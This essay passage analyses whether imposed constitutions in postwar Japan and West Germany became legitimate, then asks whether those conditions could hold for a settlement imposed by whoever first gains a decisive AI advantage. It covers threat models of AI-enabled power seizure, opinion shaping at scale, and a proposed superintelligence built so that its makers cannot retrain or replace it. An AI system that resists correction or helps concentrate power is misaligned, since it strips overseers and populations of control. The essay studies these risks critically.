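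Their conclusion leaves out what an occupier can concede. It can let local people write the constitution, limit its own demands, end its rule and grant a real power to revise the text, but only if it is willing to give up control. These concessions cost little money, but the occupier has to live with results it dislikes. Clay, for example, had to accept a German tax system he had fought for months.

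Even an occupier that concedes power depends on conditions already present in the country. West Germans and Japanese had functioning institutions to take over when the occupiers gave up control, and no armed group was waiting to seize those institutions, as the Taliban were in Afghanistan.

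## Whether later acceptance makes an imposed constitution legitimate

The conditions that separated Japan and West Germany from the failures help explain why people accepted the two constitutions, but they do not show that acceptance gave those constitutions a right to rule. Japanese lawyers were arguing about that right in the spring of 1946, before the Diet had debated the text. The most influential answer was that the Japanese people had been sovereign since the surrender, so it did not rely on later acceptance.

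### The August Revolution

The emperor proposed the new constitution as an amendment to the Meiji Constitution, yet the preamble names the Japanese people as its authors. Toshiyoshi Miyazawa, a law professor in Tokyo who had served on Matsumoto's committee, tried to reconcile the two in an article of May 1946. Mori, in *Disputes about the Legitimacy of the "New" Democratic Constitution in Postwar Japan*, and Kawagishi both set out his reasoning:

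1. The power to amend a constitution comes from the sovereign, so nobody can use it to replace the sovereign. Even the emperor could not lawfully have ended the emperor's sovereignty, which rested on divine will.
2. The new constitution made the people sovereign, which no ordinary amendment could do.
3. In August 1945 Japan accepted the Potsdam Declaration, with its promise of a government based on the freely expressed will of the people. Miyazawa read this as a demand for popular sovereignty.
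4. By accepting, Japan gave up the emperor's sovereignty. The Meiji Constitution did not allow this, so it was a revolution in the legal sense, although nobody had taken up arms.
5. The rest of the Meiji Constitution stayed in force wherever it did not conflict with the new principle. The government could therefore use the old amendment procedure to confirm a change that had already happened.

If Miyazawa's theory is right, the people were sovereign six months before MacArthur's staff started writing. He admitted that an elected convention might have been more orderly. The government rejected his theory in the Diet and claimed that an amendment could change anything in the constitution, but the theory became the standard view among constitutional scholars after 1947.

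Critics attack the third step. The Potsdam terms called for democratic government, which the Japanese cabinet thought it could provide under a sovereign emperor. Miyazawa had agreed, writing in the *Mainichi* in October 1945 that Japan could meet the terms without amending the Meiji Constitution. Mori concludes that Miyazawa constructed his later reading in hindsight, to justify a draft he had already seen. The fourth step is also doubtful. A revolution changes who holds power, and in August 1945 power went to MacArthur, whom the Japanese people could not dismiss or disobey.

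In his 2016 review of *Making We the People*, a book on the founding of postwar Japan and South Korea, the constitutional scholar Yasuo Hasebe defends the theory more modestly, as a tentative way to reconcile the emperor's edict with the preamble. He thinks the theory reveals that the people's authorship is a fiction, much like the English story that the people brought about the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which involved a Dutch invasion. Lawyers often use fictions, and this one closed a gap between two constitutions, but it can't make up for the people's lack of consent.

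*Imposed Revolution?* (2024) drops the claim that the people acted. It accepts that the Allies imposed a revolution but considers this legitimate because the Japanese government had agreed to the Potsdam terms. However, those terms promised the Japanese a free choice of government, so a general who dictates a constitution breaks the agreement that is supposed to authorise him.

Mori prefers a theory by Koji Sato, who taught at Kyoto University. Sato thinks the Meiji Constitution remained valid after the surrender and that the revolution took place in 1946, when the debates made clear that the people wanted to adopt the new principle. This makes the Japanese responsible for what they did. Mori suspects that Miyazawa's theory helped conservatives who had supported the constitution in 1946 to forget their own part and denounce it a few years later. However, anyone who accepts Sato's theory has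 to infer the people's will from a censored press and a Diet that could not refuse the constitution.

In 1957 Miyazawa stopped basing the constitution's legitimacy on its origin. He now held that a constitution is legitimate if it guarantees everyone freedom and a minimum standard of living, a view he likened to the natural law theory that the German jurist Gustav Radbruch adopted after the war. This is a stronger defence, but it won't persuade people who dislike the constitution's content. Mori points out that Japanese conservatives blame the broad rights and the pacifism on the Americans. By Miyazawa's standard, a foreign general's indefinite rule would also be legitimate if he ruled well, unless "freedom" includes the freedom to choose one's government.

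### Constituent power

A constitution's origin is usually judged by whether the people made it, using their constituent power. Hasebe thinks the idea of such a power is incoherent because millions of people cannot decide anything together until they have rules for voting and for who may vote. If the people make those rules themselves, they need earlier rules for doing so, and so on without end.

Hahm and Kim (2015), in *Making We the People*, argue that a people and its constitution create each other. They reject the idea that a people exists before its constitution, acts without outside influence and breaks completely with its past. In December 1945, for example, the Japanese government changed the election law and took the vote away from former colonial subjects living in Japan. Officials in an occupied country therefore decided who counted as "the Japanese people" before those people elected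 the Diet that debated the constitution. Hasebe sees this exclusion as a practical result of the loss of the empire, though he concedes that it was not strictly necessary.

The drafters of South Korea's 1948 constitution traced their republic to the mass protests against Japanese rule that began on 1 March 1919. The republic had not existed continuously since then, but the story gave Koreans a founding of their own, which the Japanese lacked. Hasebe admires the book's history but calls its central idea, that the people come into being as they make the constitution, "a poetic expression rather than an academic explanation". His complaint is fair because the idea describes what happens without explaining how a crowd becomes able to act.

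In *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, Law reaches a similar conclusion on political grounds. He argues that every constitution has winners and losers and always leaves some people out, so "imposed" and "unimposed" form a false dichotomy. For example, the founders of the United States protected slavery and gave enslaved people no say. Preuss (2006), in *Perspectives on Post-Conflict Constitutionalism*, adds that the winners of a revolution generally impose their principles on the losers, whom they call counter-revolutionaries.

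Even if imposition is a matter of degree, the degree still matters. Haiti's constitution of 1918, adopted after American marines dissolved the legislature, also had winners and losers, but nobody defends it on that ground. The American conventions of 1787 and 1788 shut out most of the population, but they could have rejected the text, and the men who wrote it had to live under it, whereas MacArthur's officers went home after drafting Japan's. But a constitution written by foreigners is not always worse than a domestic one. MacArthur's officers gave Japanese women equal rights, while the American founders left hundreds of thousands of people enslaved.

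The argument that no founding is pure therefore answers the objection that foreign involvement in drafting permanently disqualifies a constitution, but it gives no positive reason to obey one. It may even count against the older constitutions, since Americans did not accept the exclusion of enslaved people as normal for a founding, and needed a civil war and several amendments to begin to repair it.

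Hasebe would abandon the concept of constituent power. He follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a constitution is legitimate, whoever wrote it, as long as it works in practice and stays within moral limits. He also cites Russell Hardin, a political theorist who held that a constitution needs people's acquiescence more than their agreement. On this view, Japan's constitution has been legitimate for decades, regardless of what happened in February 1946.

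A problem with this view appears when Hasebe remarks that a federation, or even a foreign contractor, might do a government's work better than a sovereign nation-state. Most people would object to being governed by a foreign contractor, even one that did the work well. Hasebe can reply that the moral limits require a government to answer to its people's interests and aspirations. But then acquiescence is not enough, because a people can hold a government to account only if they have some way to reject what it does.

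### Consent shown by conduct

Perhaps the Japanese and Germans have gradually consented to their constitutions since the founding. They have voted in dozens of elections and taken their governments to court under them. The Diplomat (2022) describes Japanese voters who challenged electoral districts that favour rural areas, and gay and lesbian campaigners who sued for the right to form civil unions. These litigants treat the constitution as their own and use it against officials who would often prefer a narrower reading. The Japanese have also declined to amend their constitution. Hasebe cites polls by the broadcaster NHK in which support for revision fell from 41 per cent in 2007 to 26 per cent in 2016. Since the American role is common knowledge, he concludes that most Japanese don't think it makes revision necessary.

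The philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, because he would drown if he left. Going to court does not prove consent either. Prisoners sue their prisons, and a plaintiff can hope to win a case while believing that the whole system has no right to exist.

Lawsuits and votes are still better evidence of consent than staying in the country, because they can change the constitutional order. The passenger in Hume's example has no vote on the ship's course. The more a population can change the rules by taking part, the more its participation resembles consent.

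A deeper difficulty is that a constitution shapes the people who later judge it. The young Japanese who defended theirs in 1960 had learned about it at school. The political theorist Douglas Lummis describes this effect in *We, the Japanese People* (2018). Students he met in Osaka in 1961 told him that they knew what war was, that they would not fight another, and that this was written in Article 9. The students he taught in the 1970s reasoned that they could not go to war because the constitution forbids it. The younger students seemed to have got from the text a view that the older ones had reached through experience.

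Every lasting constitutional order teaches its own values, even one founded by a free people, so this teaching alone does not invalidate people's acceptance of the order. It matters more whether they also hear the case against it. The literary critic Jun Eto argued in 1980 that the Japanese had not. According to Kawagishi, he believed that the occupation's censors had hidden who wrote the constitution, turned it into a taboo, and constrained Japanese thinking ever since.

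Eto was right about the censorship, but his claim that it left a lasting taboo is hard to believe. Conservatives have attacked the constitution openly since 1952, and the party that won most of the elections was founded to replace it. Fear did limit debate, but mostly debate about the monarchy. In 1961 an extremist, enraged by a story about the imperial family, broke into the home of the publisher's president and killed a housekeeper, and the firm then refused to print even balanced articles about the monarchy. In 1990 the mayor of Nagasaki barely survived an assassination attempt after saying that the emperor bore responsibility for the war. Japanese acceptance of the symbolic emperor is therefore slightly weaker evidence than acceptance of the rest of the constitution.

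Leaving a constitution unamended is the most ambiguous sign that people accept it. Law writes that where the people truly hold power, they "can and will eventually modify or reject" a constitution they do not support. That claim is too hasty for a country where 60 per cent of legislators could want a change for decades and never get it. Informal change makes the evidence even less clear. In a review of *Making We the People*, Arrington finds little proof in the book that the Japanese people embraced peace, given how far governments reinterpreted Article 9, and objects that the book comes close to equating reinterpretation with amendment. Voters who left the text unamended may have been endorsing MacArthur's ban, the cabinet's way around it, or neither.

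### Who took power from whom

Lummis defends the Japanese constitution but readily admits that force produced it. He sees a constitution as a seizure of power and asks who took power from whom. In 1215 armed barons made King John accept Magna Carta, and few people now object to it on that ground. Rulers rarely limit their own power voluntarily. Most of the first forty articles of the Japanese constitution take power away from the emperor, the cabinet or the state and give it to the Diet or the people. Lummis therefore concludes that a temporary alliance between the occupiers and most of the population forced the constitution on the Japanese government.

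His best evidence for the alliance is an American directive from the start of the occupation. It told MacArthur to permit and favour changes that made the government less authoritarian. If Japanese people used force to bring about these changes, he was to intervene only to protect his troops and the occupation's other aims. The Americans were therefore treating the population as a possible partner against its rulers.

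The comparison with Magna Carta fails in an important respect because MacArthur, unlike the barons, was not a subject of the country's ruler. The Japanese people were also unusual allies, since nobody consulted them and they did not know who had written the text. The Americans could end the partnership at will, and they soon did. By May 1946 MacArthur was warning against demonstrations, and he banned a general strike planned for February 1947.

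Lummis concedes that the case for calling the constitution imposed looks strong if one considers only 1946, but he thinks the decades of struggle to keep it made it legitimate. This is a better argument from conduct than pointing to years without objection, because people who march and campaign for a clause make some sacrifice for it. It still leaves out those who wanted something else, who were also citizens with a right to a say.

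Preuss, a German constitutional lawyer, is more suspicious of constitutions imposed by foreign armies. In his view, an army liberates people by removing their ruler only if they see him as an obstacle to their freedom. If they accept him, the army is imposing a way of life on them. Even liberating people doesn't by itself justify writing their constitution. A constitution limits people's freedom now so that they can govern themselves better later, and Preuss argues that such limits count as freedom only when people adopt them for themselves.

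By his test for liberation, the Allies partly imposed on the Germans when they removed Hitler, because so many Germans had accepted him. But the people Hitler had invaded and murdered also had a claim, and German approval could not cancel it. A population's support for its rulers therefore cannot be the only consideration when those rulers are killing others.

Germany is also a difficult case for Preuss's conclusion that a constitution's authority depends largely on the process that produced it and only secondarily on its substance. He observes that the German people never approved the Basic Law through their constituent power, yet the great majority consider it perfectly legitimate. He defends his view partly by stressing how much the Germans contributed, even calling the drafting "a mutual learning process", though he also says that by today's standard of self-determination the Allies certainly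 imposed the Basic Law. A simpler solution is to accept that self-binding can begin after a constitution is imposed. People can take over a restraint that others designed, as long as they are free to remove it.

### When acceptance is good evidence

That freedom is one of three conditions that make acceptance informative. People must be able to debate where the order came from. Otherwise they may be approving of something that never happened, like the Japanese who welcomed the draft constitution in 1946 as their own government's proposal. They must also have a practical way to reject the order. Finally, whoever imposed it must no longer rule them, because people hide their views from someone who can punish them, and may praise an order just to get its author to leave the country sooner.

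A calculation with invented figures shows how much the second requirement matters. Suppose a people that accepts its constitution has a 0.95 probability of leaving its principles in place for fifty years. For a people that resents those principles, the probability might be 0.2 if rejection is feasible and 0.9 if it is nearly impossible. Starting from even odds, fifty years with the principles intact raise the probability of acceptance to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2), or about 83 per cent, if rejection is feasible, but only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9), or about 51 per cent, if it is nearly impossible.

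| Requirement | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Free debate about the origins | Since the end of censorship, though violence discouraged criticism of the emperor | Largely from the start, though the Allies kept some demands secret |
| A usable way to reject the order | Since 1952, by a two-thirds vote and a referendum, never tried | Since 1955, by a two-thirds vote, often used; Article 146 for the protected core |
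| The imposer no longer rules | Since 1952, but only since 1972 in Okinawa | Since 1955, with some Allied rights until unification |

Germany meets these requirements more clearly. Its parties have rewritten much of the Basic Law while keeping its principles, and in 1990 East Germany's elected parliament chose to join the Federal Republic under it, although without a referendum. The case is weakest for the core principles that are protected from amendment, because Article 146 allows them to be replaced but sets out no procedure for doing so. Japan's procedure for changing its constitution is narrower and has never been used, although it has had some influence on politics because the LDP apparently fears losing the required referendum.

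The American bases in Japan complicate the third requirement. Lummis argues that they give Washington control over much of Japan's foreign policy, because America's enemies automatically become Japan's. This limits Japan's independence but does not amount to American rule. Since 1970 either country has been able to end the security treaty on a year's notice, and Lummis himself reports that more than 80 per cent of the Japanese public want to keep it.

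Japan's national majority cannot accept the combination of a peace constitution and American bases on behalf of Okinawa, which carries most of the burden. The United States governed the islands until 1972, so the constitution did not apply there for its first 25 years. Okinawa has 0.6 per cent of Japan's land and more than 70 per cent of the American bases in the country. According to Lummis, who lives there, many people say that the peace constitution has never reached them.

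There has long been good evidence, though, that most Japanese and Germans accept their constitutions, and both constitutions protect the basic rights of those who disagree with them. These are strong reasons to think both constitutional orders are legitimate today.

### Legitimate now, justified then

The legitimacy of an imposed constitution today does not show that the victors were right to impose it. Its legitimacy now depends on how the constitutional order treats people and whether they can reject it, while the rightness of a decision made in 1946 depends on what the decision-makers knew, what else they could have done, and what right they had to decide for others. Similarly, few people think the authority of today's English courts shows that William of Normandy was right to invade in 1066.

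Acceptance came later and owed a lot to luck. MacArthur did not foresee the Korean War boom, and in January 1946 he had predicted that an imposed constitution would fail. A good outcome does not change the fact that the imposer took a risk with the country's future. Most occupation constitutions did not last, and their drafters could have promised just as sincerely that acceptance would follow.

The later success of the American text in Japan also doesn't show that imposing it was necessary. Italy's elected assembly wrote a constitution that has proved as durable as Japan's. Most of the educated Japanese who answered the poll of early 1946 wanted an elected committee to write theirs. Such a committee might have failed or produced something closer to Matsumoto's draft, but it might also have produced a constitution that nobody could call foreign.

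Japanese people alive today can accept the constitution for themselves, but they can't consent on behalf of the adults of 1946, most of whom died without a vote on it. If later approval could excuse the original imposition, anyone with enough power could impose a constitution and count on raising a generation that approved of it.

A defence of the occupiers therefore has to rest on the situation in 1945. Japan's armed forces had killed millions of people across Asia, and the survivors had a strong claim that those forces should never again escape civilian control. That claim could justify removing the old rulers and insisting on some limits, but it is much harder to see how it justified writing a whole constitution in secret and presenting it as the cabinet's own. MacArthur could have published the draft under his own name and let the Japanese vote on it, as Whitney had threatened.

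An imposed constitution can also be justified when it is imposed and lose legitimacy later. In Sejdić and Finci, the judges of the European Court of Human Rights thought Bosnia's ethnic rules had been reasonable in 1995 but were unlawful by 2009.

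## Whether those conditions could hold for an AI settlement

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would give one government or coalition more power over other countries than the Allies had over Japan and Germany. Nobody knows whether anyone will gain such power, but if someone does, the two occupations are the best historical reason to hope that everyone else will come to accept the result. It therefore matters whether the conditions behind their success could recur.

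### Who would hold the occupier's position

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for seeking such power in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to be decisive in war even against countries with nuclear weapons. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, when a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology let an American-led coalition defeat the Iraqi army in a hundred hours of ground fighting, with 292 coalition dead. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could matter as much. He considers a safety treaty with China fanciful and wants the United States to get ahead with its democratic allies and "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology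 and backed the rules with its own military power.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how one AI project could in effect become a world government. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. Whoever builds it first has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AI then speeds up research enough, the project soon has superintelligence. The project could then automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm its rivals without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It might give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

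Forethought treats this as one possibility among several and calls its advice weakly held. To prepare for it, Forethought favours a project run by several democratic governments rather than by a single country or a company. These governments would operate under an explicitly interim agreement and renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. Each member would have a fixed voting weight, because a country could otherwise gain votes by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and credible assurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty.

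The reasons for leaving out most of the world are partly practical, since the United States is unlikely to share power with everyone. But Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31 per cent in the likely member countries. By that standard, the West Germans of 1949 might have been left out too. Forethought adds that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people gains far more diversity of values than going from a hundred million to eight billion. That may be right, but it doesn't address consent, and the billions outside the coalition are the people whose acceptance would be in question.

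Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists as founding members the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the semiconductor industry. Japan and Germany would this time be among the countries imposing the terms. Members would ban the largest AI training runs outside the project. Non-members in good standing would receive equity, and the rest would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* defends at least a short monopoly because it would give the developer time to slow down for a few months or ban especially dangerous uses.

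AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, the kind of agreement with China that Aschenbrenner ruled out. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by an *AI 2040* contributor, describes how the two powers would track down the world's AI chips, move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI together. Other countries would join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and follow the rules in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth. The essay calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. Even under this cooperative plan, then, most of the world's people would live under an order made by others.

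The comparison to an occupation is an inference from the powers the plans would confer, and none of these authors makes it. Other writers on AI have drawn comparisons with 1945. In one set of scenarios for the mid-2030s, a country devastated by war or economic conflict gives up the lead in AI and finds another role, as Germany did in what became the European Union and Japan did as an economic power under American protection. Russia appears there as a counterexample, because it never accepted a lesser status. Another writer hopes that the winner of an AI war would let other countries stay sovereign, and gives Japan as an example. But Japan regained its sovereignty only in 1952, after the occupiers had rewritten its constitution.

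Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, prefers to compare AI companies to the East India Company, a private firm that taxed, policed and judged millions of people before the British Crown stepped in. She thinks AI companies are taking on public functions in the same way.

### A fight the weaker side cannot win

The earlier test of whether a group will keep to a bargain or fight also applies here. Winning is again worth 100 and losing 0. Against a leader with a decisive strategic advantage, the rest of the world might have a 0.01 chance of winning, and fighting might do it 50 units of damage. Fighting is then worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 − 50 = −49 to the rest of the world, so it will comply on practically any terms.

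| Situation | Weaker side's chance of winning | Its cost of fighting | Least it will accept | How long this lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fairly equal groups | 0.4 | 10 | 30 | Until their strength changes |
| Foreign army in the country | 0.05 | 40 | −35 | Until the army leaves |
| Decisive strategic advantage | 0.01 | 50 | −49 | Perhaps indefinitely |

The weaker side is not much more helpless under a lasting AI advantage than under military occupation. But when an occupying army leaves, people find out whether local groups want to keep the constitution. Under a lasting AI advantage, that test would never come, and a population that hated the settlement would comply as reliably as one that approved of it. Fifty years without unrest would therefore give an observer no evidence about whether people accepted the order.

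The stronger side's promises are also unreliable. If it would lose 2 by disarming everyone else, fighting would be worth 0.99 × 100 − 2 = 97 to it. Peace is worth 100 in total, so self-interest would lead it to leave the others no more than 3. A treaty that promised them 30 would last only as long as the stronger side chose to be generous.

The economist Herschel Grossman's model extends this problem to elections. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, imagines two parties whose dispute keeps coming back. Each time, a vote or some other contest decides which of them sets policy until the next one, within limits that the constitution sets. The loser can fight instead of accepting the result, and the winner can ignore the limits, so each has to prefer the long-run value of obeying. It follows from his conditions that a party that has just lost will obey only if

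(1 − ρ) × x + ρ × E ≥ Q − c

Here x is the share of the dispute that the loser still gets, E is the share it expects on average in later rounds, and ρ is the weight it gives to the future, between 0 and 1. Q is its chance of winning a war, and c is the harm a war would do to it, relative to the importance of the dispute. For an AI leader with Q = 0.99 and c = 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.97. Whoever outvoted the leader would still have to give it an average of about 97 per cent of what it wanted over time, so elections could decide almost nothing.

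Grossman concludes that parties can settle a dispute constitutionally only if none has too big an advantage in a conflict and none considers the dispute too important relative to the losses from fighting. His two examples of failure are the secession of the Southern states in 1861 and the Nazi takeover in 1933.

All the figures for AI are invented, and the argument applies only if the advantage is decisive. A country that still has a working nuclear deterrent, or that makes chips the leader needs, can do much better than 0.01.

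### Conditions that have a counterpart

| Condition in Japan and West Germany | Counterpart in an AI settlement |
|---|---|
| Working state institutions | Yes, in many countries |
| Growth | Yes, perhaps far more |
| Demands that many people already shared | Possible, but with much closer monitoring |
| A stake for groups that could wreck the settlement | Only while such groups exist |
| A practical power to revise the terms | On paper |
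| A discredited old regime | No |
| A shared enemy and a protector | Partly |
| An occupier that stopped ruling | None that outsiders could count on |
| Other countries to compare with | Not if the settlement is worldwide |

An AI settlement could most easily surpass the postwar cases in economic growth. In the story in *Introducing Plan A*, the economy at times doubles within a year, and a payment to each citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The essay calls this part a pleasant fantasy. But even a thousandth of the 2035 payment would be $1,600, far more than the roughly $55 of aid per person that Japan received over the first two years of its occupation.

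West Germans and Japanese earned most of their growth in their own factories, though, and the Americans needed them as allies against the Soviet Union. Under an AI settlement, people would instead receive a dividend from machines that someone else owns, and the owner could stop paying it. A Forethought essay on middle powers (countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea) describes citizens who are very rich in absolute terms but whose countries have lost most of their relative economic power.

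The same essay also offers some hope, because AI needs factories, physical labour and expertise to produce most things of value, and most of these inputs are outside the United States. If AI companies also have to compete on price, much of the gain could go to other countries, which would then keep some power of their own.

An imposer could insist only that nobody else build superintelligence or weapons of similar power, and leave other countries to run their own affairs. Many people would probably want such a ban anyway, as many Japanese wanted Article 9. But Japanese governments could reinterpret Article 9 until it allowed armed forces, and a ban on rival AI would fail in its purpose if it were reinterpreted that loosely. Enforcing it would also take more intrusive checks. Under Plan A, inspectors keep track of nearly every AI chip, and AI-assisted industry may grow only in special zones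 that all parties monitor.

In the postwar cases and in Iraq and Afghanistan, a lot depended on whether the groups that could wreck the settlement gained anything from it. Before anyone gains a decisive advantage in AI, such groups exist, chiefly the nuclear powers and the countries that supply the chip industry. Forethought's list of founding members is consistent with giving these groups a stake. Once someone has a decisive advantage, there may be no group left that could wreck the settlement. An imposer that had learned from Iraq only to give such groups a stake would then have no reason to share the benefits with anyone.

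Forethought's renegotiation date is the closest parallel to Article 146, which allowed the Germans to replace the Basic Law by a free decision, though Forethought makes no comparison with Germany. Its example is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began in 1964 under interim agreements and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. Forethought argues that designing a world government is very hard and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from AI.

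This is a good reason to avoid permanent terms, but a right to renegotiate is worth little if the other side does not need to agree. West Germany was much stronger in 1955 than in 1949, so its right to replace the Basic Law became more useful. Outsiders might sign an interim AI agreement when they could hold out for a payoff of 30, then renegotiate when they would have to settle for −49.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, finds a similar fault in the plan's rules. Countries would decide by majority, "weighted by bargaining clout", whether a way of training AI was safe. The critique objects that this only lets the strong use force with better information, whereas contracts and constitutions are meant to limit what the parties can bargain over. If one party held nearly all the clout, its opinion would settle every question.

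### Conditions that do not

The governments that would have to submit to an AI settlement have not lost a war against those imposing it, and most have done nothing to forfeit their authority. The best defence of the Allies in 1945 therefore does not apply, because it rested on what Japan and Germany owed their victims. Brazil and Nigeria owe nothing comparable to whichever country builds superintelligence first. An AI disaster might discredit the race to build more powerful systems, and in Plan A alarming incidents do push the American government to act. But such incidents would discredit only the companies and governments in the race.

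A common enemy is easier to find. A coalition of democracies could offer protection against China, as the United States did against the Soviet Union, and Forethought thinks middle powers should use the fact that Washington needs them to beat China. That need would end once the United States had won. The Soviet threat gave the Americans a reason to treat West Germans and Japanese well for decades, but a coalition with no rival left would have less reason to be considerate. Everyone would still fear engineered diseases and AI that escapes human control, but the protector would own the most powerful AI and so might be the source of the danger.

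It is also unclear what leaving would mean for an AI leader. The Allies gave up the power to overrule the Japanese and West German governments after seven to ten years. An AI leader that gave up its monopoly would let others build superintelligence, which the monopoly was meant to prevent. In Plan A, the two powers hand what the essay calls the "sovereignty layer" of government to AI systems around 2040, once they are very certain that the systems are aligned (that is, reliably pursue the goals people intend). Elected and unelected leaders still make everyday policy, but the AI systems control the nuclear missiles. This would be more like Bosnia with a High Representative whom no foreign government could recall than like the end of an occupation.

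*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) tests this kind of arrangement, a superintelligent authority with a limited mandate, against six requirements that political theorists and AI safety researchers have proposed, including accountability, the ability to correct the authority, and freedom from domination. The arrangement fails four. Better institutions might repair two of these failures, but Rost thinks political theory has no answer yet to an authority whose reasons citizens cannot follow, or to one so capable that they could never effectively contest what it does. Even under Joseph Raz's theory, which bases authority only on whether people do better by following its directives, people must be able to judge the authority's record. This matters for the Japanese precedent because Hasebe relied on Raz to defend a constitution that foreigners had written.

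Acceptance of a constitution also depends on being able to compare it with alternatives. West Germans could look across the border at East Germany, and Japanese critics of the constitution could study how other democracies organised their armies. Both could read foreign newspapers or emigrate. Under a worldwide settlement, people would have no other system to compare with theirs and nowhere else to go. Stanger's rule for AI platforms is that "a person who can leave is a citizen" and a person who cannot is a subject, so everyone would be a subject. Most occupation constitutions failed, but the damage stayed mainly within one country. The mistakes of a worldwide settlement would affect everyone. Forethought gives this as a reason to keep middle powers strong, because if America were dominant, the failure of its political system would be a global failure.

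### Opinion and entrenchment

Acceptance is informative only if people can hear the case against the order they live under, as the Japanese could after the occupation's censorship ended. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, raises the possibility that AI companies could "shape public opinion at scale". An imposer that supplied the systems people use to read, search and ask for advice could do this without banning anything, by making its critics slightly harder to find and its own arguments slightly better for decades. High approval in polls might then show only how well the imposer had persuaded people.

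People can also change their minds through deliberation, without being manipulated. Stanger describes how Taiwan's digital ministry recruited 447 citizens by lottery in 2024 to deliberate online about deepfake scams. Support for forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the drawbacks. An AI adviser might help whole populations reason this way. The result would be worth trusting if people could choose among advisers with different owners, but much less so if the government they were judging had trained the only one.

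AI could also keep an order in place without persuading anyone to accept it. Occupying armies are made up of people who want to go home, cost money and sometimes refuse orders. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robotic police and soldiers would no longer have to fear coups or popular revolts. He has authoritarian states in mind, but *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that the danger is the same if a democracy builds superintelligence first, because whoever controls it can defeat any opposition. Its example is the head of a military research programme who decides to seize power. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* considers a sitting American president more likely to do so, since dangerous technology naturally falls under the president's authority and many of the early steps would look like ordinary national security.

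The United States was a democracy with elections, a budget and difficult allies when it imposed terms on Japan and Germany in 1945, and it remained one. This condition is easy to overlook because it held in failed impositions as well as successful ones. Whoever imposes an AI settlement may not be a democracy, or may not remain one. Forethought wants several governments in control partly so that if one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

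### The case for going ahead

Defenders of these plans can reply that abundance changes how much a dispute matters as well as how much there is to share. In Grossman's condition, c rises when the dispute matters less to the stronger side. If the leader is already so rich that taking everything would hardly benefit it, c might be 0.5 instead of 0.02, and the share it insists on falls from 97 per cent to 49. Forethought argues that the United States could become as rich as it liked and keep itself safe without ever controlling other countries, and that such control is not an important goal for it anyway. This is plausible for disputes about money but less convincing for disputes about religion, borders or who commands the AI, because nobody can settle those by producing more.

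AI might also make promises easier to believe. In 1946 the Japanese had to take MacArthur's word about the emperor. Forethought suggests that middle powers demand a superintelligence built to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, so that the United States could not break its promise even if a later president wanted to. But Forethought also says this would be very hard, because the Americans would have to be unable to retrain the system, replace it or bomb its data centres, which means giving it military and political power permanently. Outsiders could not confirm that by inspecting one training run, because they would have to work out "who would win this civil war".

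Plan A relies on simpler checks. It estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that such verification does not address the problem of commitment. He is right that detecting a violation is different from being able to punish it, but early warning is valuable while the other side can still respond.

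Forethought's middle-powers essay therefore also proposes kill switches, which would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off from AI. Suppose this raised the leader's loss from breaking the agreement from 2 to 60. Breaking it would then be worth 99 − 60 = 39 to the leader, and a settlement that left the others as much as 61 could last. A country that might soon dominate the world has an obvious motive to refuse kill switches or disable them later.

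Waiting also has drawbacks. *Introducing Plan A* points out that arms control agreements tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did, and that training dangerous AI will take less and less hardware. Delay would also postpone cures for diseases and leave the world exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Plan A is a compromise in which superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, stress that the intervening years are for spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible.

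The most serious reply is that refusing to plan a settlement may not prevent one. If the first project to reach superintelligence can dominate the world, it will set the terms by default, and Forethought's coalition would be better than one company's chief executive. That is a good argument for preferring the coalition to an autocrat, but it does not give the coalition a right to rule, and the argument is weaker if there is still time to stop anyone from gaining that much power.

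### Limits that come before the power

Consent came late in Japan and West Germany, which was possible because the people under the two constitutions regained power of their own. With AI, the order may have to be reversed. *The Enlightened Absolutists* argues that limits on an AI developer must be in place before the capability arrives, because it may be too late to impose them afterwards. Its main precedent is England after 1688, where limits on royal power held because the king depended on Parliament for money and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove him. A ruler with an automated economy and army would need neither taxpayers nor soldiers, so any dependence of this kind has to be established while the developer still needs other people.

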